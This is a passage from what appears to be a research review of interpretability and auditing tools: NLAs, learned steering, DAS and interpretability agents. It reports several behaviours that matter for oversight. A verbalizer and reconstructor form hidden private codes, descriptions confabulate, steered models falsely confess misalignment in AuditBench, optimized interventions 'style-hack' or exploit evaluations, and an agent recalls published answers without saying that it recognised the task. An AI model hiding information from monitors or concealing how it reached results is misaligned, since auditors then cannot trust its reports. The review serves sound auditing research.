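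The second result covers only 35 conversations and assumes that the NLA's original descriptions were true, which is doubtful. Denamganaï made this assumption because checking claims about an activation directly would require knowing what the activation represents. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the checkable claims made by the released Qwen NLA. Some of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no true one to pick. The tiny changes in angle don't depend on this assumption, so they still show that changing a claim has little effect on the NLA's reward.

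When a separate language model reworded the descriptions in Denamganaï's experiment, the typical reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it would have with a description from another conversation. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the released NLAs mostly use ordinary English rather than a hidden code. However, one rewrite in 20 moved the reconstruction by more than 25% of that distance, and Denamganaï couldn't tell from the text which rewrites would do so.

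Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes made from templates, so the correct content of every description was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. To check whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the parts of the description that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. These toy models are very different from real NLAs, but the results show that ordinary training can produce a hidden code and that a second reconstructor can expose it.

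### Descriptions of silent reasoning

Auditors would most like to use NLAs on reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Math problems are a good test because researchers can compare a description with the problem, the model's answer and the correct method.

In one such test, researchers gave about 900 competition problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and made them answer immediately, without written working. They then used Anthropic's released NLAs to describe the activation just before the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the researchers used the median grade.

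Gemma and Llama each got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right and 78 wrong. Qwen's NLA did much worse than the other two.

| What the description contains | Gemma, correct answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
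| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. More often, descriptions mixed useful and irrelevant material. For a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar would buy, the description mentioned dividing a dollar by 25 cents, but it also mentioned quarter-cent candies and gave both 4 and 41 as possible answers.

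Even good descriptions may not report the model's reasoning. A verbalizer that can work out the problem and the answer from an activation could invent a solution connecting them. Inventing one is easier when the answer is right, which fits the pattern in the table, but the pattern could also arise because the models reason more clearly about problems they can solve. The descriptions almost never explained the mistakes behind wrong answers, where a report of the reasoning would be most useful. Across the full set of problems, only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a description that explained the error reasonably convincingly.

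The researchers also tested whether the NLAs were precise enough to follow such reasoning. They compared each NLA's reconstructions with the average activation at the same position across all the problems. For Qwen, the average was closer to the true activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. When they used many versions of the soup problem that differed only in the price of a can, the average across those versions was closer than the reconstructions from any of the three NLAs.

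An NLA can have a high variance explained on ordinary text and still fail this test, because the activations for similar problems are close together. Suppose predicting the average activation for every text gives an error of 100 units and the NLA's error is 30, so its variance explained is 0.7. If predicting the average soup-problem activation for every soup price gives an error of only 10 units, an NLA with an error of 30 has a variance explained of 1 − 30/10 = −2 on those problems. The NLA might still pick up some differences between prices, as Gemma's clearly did, but we can't tell that from its overall score.

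As another baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the problem and ten examples of NLA descriptions, but not the activation, and invented descriptions in the same style. The activation could be rebuilt as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the NLA's own. A single invented description usually did worse, so the NLA's descriptions probably contain something that a typical guess lacks. But because a description that merely fits the problem can score just as well, a good reconstruction isn't evidence that the reasoning in the description took place.

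An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B had a similar flaw. When it received the activations for the text of a problem, it wrote fluent solutions that reached the right answer. It apparently did so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong.

A smaller experiment on multiplication gives some evidence that NLAs read the target's calculations. In 137 cases where Qwen2.5-7B wrote a wrong digit, the NLA's description pointed to the same wrong digit 64% of the time and to the correct digit only once. If the verbalizer were solving the problem itself, it should have found the correct digit more often. But the verbalizer began as a copy of Qwen, so it might make the same mistakes. It may also complete calculations that the target has only begun, since its descriptions matched the digit Qwen went on to write in 90.5% of cases overall, while a simple classifier trained on activations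 from the same layer was right only 50.8% of the time.

### Changing what the training rewards

If reconstruction doesn't reward true descriptions, one option is to change the model so that the information in it is easier to read. Dingeto trained the target model to keep chosen information in a form a simple classifier can detect. With toy models, new NLAs then described this information almost perfectly, and the hidden codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, the descriptions were right about it 44% to 46% of the time, while descriptions of an unmodified model were almost never right. The method requires developers to decide in advance what an auditor will need to know, and to retrain the model before the audit.

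Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. They first repeated Anthropic's training method on the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. To judge the results, they had the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answer questions using only a description, check the description's claims against the text, and look for faults in the writing, each in a separate step.

As training went on, readers could answer more questions from the descriptions, including questions about details beyond the general topic, but more of the descriptions' claims lacked support. This increase differs from the flat rate Anthropic found for Claude and agrees with Zhang and Turner's result for Qwen. The difference might come from the models or the judges.

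A false description can be useful. In one example, the source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave several invented names, such as Kristopher Ellis, as the person's real name, but a reader could still learn that the passage was revealing somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues also identified information that ordinary reconstruction can't reward. The reconstructor has to make a single estimate, even if a description fits many different activations. When all activations have a length of 1, the smallest average error it can achieve is:

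Smallest error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. A more informative description gets no extra reward if it leaves this average unchanged.

For example, suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. If the reconstructor guesses "right" after reading "horizontal", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for right, left, up and down, which also average 2. The description is true and useful, but it doesn't reduce the average error of this guess.

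The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise. The noisy copy is a × h + b × ε, where h is the activation, ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1, so a larger b means more noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies about halfway between "right" and "up". Without a description, the reconstructor has to settle on an estimate between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the reconstructor's estimate improves and the verbalizer gets a reward.

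The reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description. With only noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. Most of the useful feedback comes from the levels in between. Lek and colleagues show that the total is related to the probability of the true activation given the description. In the four-direction example, the description "horizontal" gets a reward of about log 2, or one bit, because it halves the number of possibilities.

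Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and made fewer unsupported claims:

| Target model | Training method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Correct classifications from the description | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary reconstruction | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary reconstruction | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
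| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary reconstruction | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were slightly less useful for predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, but slightly more useful for Gemma. Lek and colleagues note differences in how they ran the models, so the new reward may not have caused all of the improvement.

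Most checkable claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the decline that ordinary reinforcement learning causes, keeping the rate of unsupported claims near or below the already high level measured after the warm start. The judge also skipped claims about the model's hidden computation, because it couldn't check them against the source text.

The new reward still favours whatever helps recover the activation, including false claims. Training could penalize claims that the source text doesn't support, but Lek and colleagues warn that this would push the verbalizer away from information that only the activation contains, which is what auditors want from an NLA.

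## Does a learned steering intervention reveal a model's behaviour or create it?

A steering intervention can reveal behaviour a model already had or create new behaviour, and success alone doesn't show which. If adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model confess to sabotage, the vector may have weakened something that was preventing a true confession, or it may have made a model that never sabotaged anything write a false one. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves without the intervention, but researchers usually judge steering methods by the steered model's output.

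*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) includes a simple case in which steering creates a behaviour. A small network learns to get from a start square to a goal in a grid with two routes. It is trained only to reach the goal, and the researchers then use steering to make it prefer one route. The result is useful for control, but it isn't evidence that the network already had a hidden preference.

### From a subtraction to a policy

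The simplest steering vector needs no training, because it is only the difference between two average activations. For example:

v = (average of h on honest answers) − (average of h on dishonest answers)

At the next level, gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model produces a wanted output. For a prompt x and a wanted response y, the loss is:

L(v) = −log p(y | x, h + v)

Here p is the probability of y when the model runs with v added to its activation h.

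The third level replaces the fixed vector with a model that chooses interventions. A hypernetwork, which is a network that generates parameters for another network, can write a new steering vector for every instruction and prompt. A steering policy can choose again at every token. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes:

J(π) = average of r(y), where y is the model's output when h + π(h) replaces h

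The reward r depends only on the output. Suppose one policy gets correct answers by strengthening the computation the model normally uses, and another gets the same answers by activating a computation it otherwise never uses. Both have the same J, so training does not favour the first. A penalty on large or numerous changes narrows the set of policies training favours, but a small intervention can still be unnatural.

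In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork on about 16,000 instructions such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". The hypernetwork is a shortened copy of the target model, and its best version also reads the target's activations on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini gave the steered answers separate grades from 0 to 2 for following the prompt, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0.

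With Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer scored 0.61 on instructions that were not in its training data. Vectors trained separately for each instruction scored 0.51, vectors computed by subtraction scored 0.18, and putting the instruction in the prompt scored 0.76. More optimization therefore gave more control, but it did not give more evidence about the target model. If a model writes C++ because a user asks for it, that is not evidence of a hidden tendency to write C++, and neither is getting C++ from a vector that works nearly as well as the request.

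### What a policy learns from a benchmark score

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a small policy network to pick one of about 16,000 SAE features to amplify for each token Gemma-2-2B generates. On most tasks, the policy earns a reward when the model's final answer is right. Cho and colleagues then treat the policy's choices as evidence of which features drive the model's behaviour.

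Their controls show that the answer format explains some of the improvement. Steering raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 52.1% to 55.4%, but the unsteered model sometimes lost marks by not answering with a letter. In a separate single run, forcing the unsteered model to answer A, B, C or D raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%. The policy that chooses which features to steer reached 55.55%, only 0.36 points higher.

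Two other tests, BBQ and HarmBench, compared the policy with cruder ways of choosing a feature. BBQ contains questions that invite social stereotypes, and HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

| Feature amplified | BBQ, ambiguous questions | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 41.5% |
| A random feature | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| The most active feature | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| The policy's choice | 65.9% | 49.1% |

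On BBQ, only the policy improved on the unsteered model, so its choices seem to have mattered. On HarmBench, random features produced about half of the policy's gain, and the most active feature produced 86%. The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs. The same classifier provided both the policy's reward and the test scores, so Cho and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain reflects optimization against that classifier.

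Cho and colleagues also tested each policy on other tasks. The MMLU policy lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 10 points, while the mathematics policy barely affected accuracy on MMLU. They argue that if the policies had learned shortcuts specific to one dataset, each would have harmed performance on the other's task. But this pattern doesn't rule out a shortcut, because an MMLU policy that had mostly learned to make the model answer with a letter could also lower accuracy on mathematics problems, even if the mathematics policy did no harm on MMLU.

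*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained adapter that can amplify or suppress many features at once. The method is called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), but it trains the adapter on a preference loss, which falls as the model favours the better of two responses more strongly. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter reduced this loss from 6.09 to 2.46, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero. Gemma's win rate against a reference model, as judged by another model, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

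Ferrao and colleagues tested what the adapter relied on by switching off its changes to one group of features at a time. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, switching off the changes to features labelled as style or formatting raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while doing the same for features about subjects such as ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. They call this reliance on presentation "style-hacking", and suggest that the adapter shows what preference training does to a model.

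The removal test is good evidence about the adapter but weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. Training all of Gemma-2-9B's weights on the same preference loss reached a similar loss of 2.74 and kept the model's mathematics accuracy at 78%. The adapter and full training therefore changed the model in very different ways, despite sharing an objective. The contrast was smaller for Gemma-2-2B, which lost most of its mathematical ability under both methods.

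A policy can also supply information that the target never had. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a policy changes SAE features inside a robot controller whose weights stay fixed. The policy can use the robot's estimated state and information about neighbouring robots, as well as the controller's activations. Any change in the robots' behaviour may therefore come from what the policy observes rather than from anything the controller already represented.

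### Copying a direction can activate an unused pathway

Researchers also use learned interventions to locate information inside a model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a common way to train the linear alignment maps discussed earlier. It searches for a direction where copying the value from one run into another changes the model's answer as intended. Because the copied value comes from a real run, this may seem safer than adding an arbitrary vector.

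Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can still find a direction the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate the problem with a network of three neurons that returns its input, x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. To copy from a run with activation h′ along a direction v of length 1, researchers calculate:

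new h = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Suppose we copy the component of h along one direction from a run on 5 into a run on 1. Copying along the third neuron's direction changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Copying along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes h to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second intervention works because the first neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and copying that difference also changes the second neuron, which affects the output. Both interventions produce the same output as a normal run on 5, but the second uses a pathway that is inactive in every normal run.

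Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task of identifying who receives the drink. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's activation separately. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity cannot affect later computation. They measured how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 0% means no change and 100% means no preference left.

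| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. If the MLP normally carried the name order, this should have weakened the preference too. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues give other evidence that the model does use the direction in the layer's output.

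The developers of DAS disagree with the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note that removing the ineffective part of a faithful direction can make it fail. In the toy network, this removal shortens the third neuron's direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along the shortened direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. But rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives 5 again, contrary to a footnote in the reply. The illusory direction also gives 5 after its ineffective part is removed and the remainder is rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

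Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 result as a failed search, because copying the direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may jointly produce the answer and that three effects of this size would together reliably change it. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer it was fitted to, and that it needs to be tested on other facts.

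Both sides accept that copying a direction can activate a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive. Wu and colleagues consider this an interesting fact about the network's structure, but an auditor needs to know whether the pathway affects the model's behaviour when nobody intervenes.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these hidden pathways and notes that unnatural activations can also be harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to measure how readily DAS uses them. On a gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes went mainly through the planted pathways. On a second task, where the model's own signal was strong, the share was at most 7% for GPT-2 but 47% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment doesn't measure how common natural hidden pathways are, but it shows that gradient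 descent often used the planted ones.

### Limiting what the interpreter can do

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a hypernetwork to DAS that chooses both the direction and the tokens to copy between. When told to target a city's country, it can copy from "Paris" into the end of "Vienna", so that Llama 3 8B completes "Vienna is in" with "France". The method's score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for leaving other attributes alone.

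Sun and colleagues warn that training rewards powerful methods such as HyperDAS for "hacking" evaluations, and that these methods may inject new information into the model. HyperDAS could have scored well by checking whether a question concerned the chosen attribute and intervening only if it did, so they withheld from its hypernetwork which attribute the question asked about. HyperDAS also learned solutions that spread one token's activation over many others or blended many activations. These scored about 94%, as high as more interpretable solutions, but failed when each token could exchange information with only one other. The researchers added a training penalty that pushed HyperDAS towards such one-to-one pairs.

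These limits don't fully settle whether HyperDAS interprets the model or edits it. For city names with three tokens, the best version usually read the attribute from the last token but wrote it to the second-to-last. If a model stores an attribute in one place, it should be read and written there. A version designed to treat reading and writing alike scored 76.9%, compared with 84.7% for the best version and 76.0% for an older method. The symmetrical version may just be harder to train, but much of the improvement over the older method depended on treating reading and writing differently, which is difficult to interpret.

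### Steering as evidence for an explanation

Steering can also test a description from an NLA, whose training rewards reconstruction and not truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a steering vector, which they added at that one token:

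new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the steering. When α was large enough, the model no longer ended the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

"Rabbit" disappeared after an intervention made before the model had written any of the second line, which supports the claim about planning. The appearance of "mouse" is weaker evidence, because steering strongly enough towards mice could put one in the poem whether or not the model had a plan. In a separate toy experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description altered which responses the model predicted would earn a reward, and had more effect than a random vector. This makes it less likely that any intervention of the same size would have had the same effect.

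The mathematics test of NLAs shows why a random vector may not be a sufficient control. On one problem, Gemma wrongly gave the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which seemed to explain the mistake. The researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered with the difference between the vectors for the original and edited descriptions, and Gemma gave the correct answer. But a vector made the same way from another problem also produced the correct answer 17% of the time.

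A single success is therefore weak evidence. Even if the right vector always worked, success would be only about six times as likely with it as with the unrelated one (1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9). Trying many cases makes a lucky success more likely. If ten unrelated vectors each had an independent 17% chance, at least one would succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The description was also easy to guess. Claude Opus identified the mistake without seeing the description, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten descriptions it invented from the problem and the answer.

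In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent a tool that steered the target model by adding a vector, derived from honest and dishonest answers, at every token. The agent could compare the target's steered answer with its normal one. Across all the target models, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 22.3% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the target.

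The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. Agents noticed the difference between the two answers and pursued these false leads instead of continuing a more productive search. The vector came from a plain subtraction, so steering can create behaviour even when the intervention isn't optimized. The false admissions may have occurred because the honest examples differed from the dishonest ones in other ways, such as a greater willingness to admit fault. But the vector based on response openings that drew out confessions helped the agent with eight of the 14 behaviours.

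### Controls for a steering result

The learned methods differ in what they compared their interventions with:

| Method | Controls in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| HyperSteer | Prompting, subtraction and separately trained vectors; new instructions and prompts; fluency |
| HyperDAS | An older search method; attributes that should not change; one-to-one copying |
| Control Reinforcement Learning | Random and most active features; restricted answer format; other tasks |
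| FSRL | Training all the weights; switching off groups of the adapter's changes; knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics tests |
| Policy Gradient Steering | A random activation baseline; steering strength chosen on validation data only |

Adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and tokens, shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. But a random direction in 4,000 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it may miss every direction the model uses. A harder test uses an unrelated vector from the same procedure, such as one from a different mathematics problem. If that vector works as often as the original, the result doesn't support an explanation specific to the original vector.

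Adding a direction shows what effects it can have, but testing whether the model relies on it also involves removing it from the unsteered model. Removal replaces an activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v is the direction scaled to length 1. If the model relies on the direction, it should then show less of the behaviour. FSRL's removal test doesn't check this, because it switches off parts of the adapter rather than parts of the original model.

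Removing one direction doesn't always show whether a network normally relies on it. When the toy network's input is 1, removing the illusory direction changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing the third neuron's direction has the same effect on the output. But setting both of the first two neurons to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the network didn't need them. Researchers should therefore also remove or replace the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP. This test can still mislead if another component compensates for the change.

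Testing a vector on new prompts shows whether it affects a general tendency or only the cases it was trained on. The new prompts should differ in wording and subject, and some should describe situations where the behaviour should not occur. Researchers should fix the layer and strength before this test, because choosing them by their results on the test prompts would bring back the selection problem.

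Side effects show how specific the intervention is. A vector that supposedly removes deception but also ruins arithmetic may have damaged the model in a way that happens to reduce deceptive answers. FSRL's mathematics score collapsed, which the preference loss alone would not have shown.

Auditors can test a steered confession by applying the same vector to a similar model that lacks the suspected behaviour. If that model also confesses, the confession is weak evidence that the target has the behaviour. If only the target confesses, auditors have a lead to check in ordinary conversations without steering.

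## Do interpretability agents find mechanisms or recall and guess them?

Interpretability agents use the results of their experiments, but they can also recall published findings or guess an answer from the task, and you can't tell from a correct answer which they did. This matters more as agents take over whole investigations, including the choice of interventions and controls. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations of a model's neurons.

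### How an agent investigates a component

MAIA (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early interpretability agent that studied neurons in image models and chose its own test images. If a neuron was active on pictures of dogs on grass, MAIA could generate images of a dog indoors and an empty lawn, then compare the neuron's activations on each.

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* does the same kind of work on language models. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the layer and number of one component of a known circuit, 20 prompts for the circuit's task, and four tools. The first tool lists the tokens in a prompt with their positions. The second shows which tokens an attention head reads from. The third, the logit lens, shows which words a component's output makes more likely. The fourth, activation patching, copies a component's output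 from one prompt's run into another's, as Munigety did with GPT-2.

In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, lists a few hypotheses and writes new experiments to tell them apart. When it decides it has enough evidence, it submits a description of the component. Once every component has a description, Claude groups the components by function, without running more experiments.

In one run, an agent examined head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2, which helps the model predict that John gave the drink to Mary. The first results showed that the head attended mostly to the recipient's name and made the model more likely to write it. The agent suggested five explanations, including that the head tracks acts of giving, that it finds whichever person isn't acting, and that it looks for names early in the sentence. The agent then tried sentences about talking and listening, reversed the order of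 the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting and doesn't do this for companies. It also wrote that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments tested this claim.

### Agreement with published research

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that other researchers had already explained. Two complete the sentence about Mary and John, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four each do a different task: picking a later year, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit has between 8 and 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven groups.

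GPT-5 matched each of the agent's component descriptions to the published group description that fitted best, and the agent scored a point if the component belonged to that group. GPT-5 scored the agent's descriptions of whole groups in a similar way. A third measure compared only which components the agent and the original researchers had grouped together, so it didn't need a scorer.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds. Its results were often close to the published ones, but it did no better overall than the one-pass system, which can't choose its own experiments. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar result for SAE features. An agent that could run causal experiments and revise its explanations only matched delphi, EleutherAI's one-pass software, even though the agent was built to fix delphi's failures.

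Either the extra experiments didn't help, or they helped in ways the scores didn't measure. For example, the agent's experiments with companies helped it learn something about the limits of what head 9 in layer 9 does, but the scorer only had to recognize the nearest published group and could have done so from a much vaguer description. More autonomous systems can get higher scores when their feedback resembles the test. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several agents revise explanations of neurons using the neurons' activations, and the revised explanations predict activations better than one-pass explanations do.

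High agreement is also easy to reach on some of the published circuits. In the circuit for years, all four MLPs belong to one group and all eight attention heads to the other, so sorting components by type alone would put every one in the right group. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 listed heads fetch the object's name. An agent could score 62.5% by giving every head this description, without running an experiment.

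The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which copies information from the preceding token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still a strong tendency, which partly supports the published label, but an agent that accurately described the exceptions could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

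The discrepancies were larger among the 40 heads that supposedly fetch an object's name. Across 500 examples, head 3 of layer 18 attended most to the correct object 89% of the time, as expected. Head 5 of layer 24 did so only 17% of the time, and the word it promoted most was a wrong object in 66% of cases.

### Remembering and guessing the answer

Claude Opus 4.1 could describe one of the circuits from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task without any tools, it listed specific heads and their functions. It correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, but wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, the scorer, also reproduced much of the circuit from memory, with more errors.

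The researchers would probably have missed this if they hadn't asked. During the investigations, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. But the one-pass system called head 9 of layer 9 a "name mover", a term the original researchers invented. Neither system reproduced the published circuit perfectly, so imperfect results aren't evidence that a model has no memory of the answer.

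An agent can also do well by guessing. Claude repeatedly said it didn't recognize the box-tracking circuit, but it outlined a plausible mechanism in which some heads link each object to its box, others use the box named in the question to find the right link, and late heads copy the object's name to the end. The published study found broadly the same mechanism. Any model that solves the task needs to do something similar, so a researcher could guess this mechanism from a single example.

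To find out whether the agent used its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the GPT-2 circuit with randomly shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

They tried an α of 0, which leaves the results unchanged, and values from 0.5 to 1. The accuracy of both systems barely fell until α was above 0.7, then dropped substantially. If the agent had only been reciting the circuit from memory, its accuracy would have stayed high even when the results were pure noise, so it must have been using the experiments.

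The small effect of moderate noise is harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled gaps from memory or the real pattern may have remained visible. Suppose the logit lens gives the recipient's name a probability of 90%. With α at 0.7, shuffling typically moves 63 percentage points to a random word and leaves 27 on the name. This would be misleading on one prompt, but over ten prompts the name would get 27% each time while the 63% went to different words, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

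The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory either. The agent knew the number of the head it was studying, so it could have used a remembered answer when the results were unclear and abandoned it when they plainly disagreed. A shuffled control would be a better test. It would give the agent real results from a head that suppresses a name, labelled as coming from a head that copies one. An agent that relied on the evidence would describe suppression. The noise test also covered only the circuit that Claude could recite, so it provides no evidence about how much the agent guessed on the other five circuits.

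### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A head has two sets of weights that researchers can swap separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens the head reads from, and the OV weights determine what information it passes on. The distance between two heads is:

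distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a swap. With base-2 logarithms, its square root is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the two sets of predictions have nothing in common. For example, if a swap lowered the probability of "Mary" from 90% to 50% and raised that of "John" from 10% to 50%, the square root would be about 0.38.

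Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples. They then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which is the average over all heads of:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, and a negative score means they are closer to another group than to their own.

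| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-pass system, average | One-pass system, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
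| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems found groups that were clearly better than random, so their descriptions contain some information about the heads. The agent again had no consistent advantage over the other system. The published groups usually had higher silhouette scores than the systems' average, but still far below 1. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On the fifth, the Pythia circuit, the correlation was only 0.03.

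The silhouette score depends only on which heads are grouped together, so exchanging the descriptions of two groups would leave it unchanged. It can support the claim that two heads do the same thing, but it can't show what they do. An agent rewarded for this score could measure the swaps itself, group the heads by distance and attach arbitrary descriptions. It could also put all the unimportant heads in one group, because swapping two heads that hardly affect the output changes little, even if their functions are unrelated.

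The agent in this study had no tool for swapping weights, so it couldn't aim for a high score. But Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs, which would also be optimization. On the acronym circuit, the average grouping from either system scored about 0, while the best scored 0.30, almost twice the score of the published groups. The best grouping may reveal something that the original researchers missed, or it may just happen to score well. Researchers would need to test the descriptions as well to tell which.

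### Circuits with known answers

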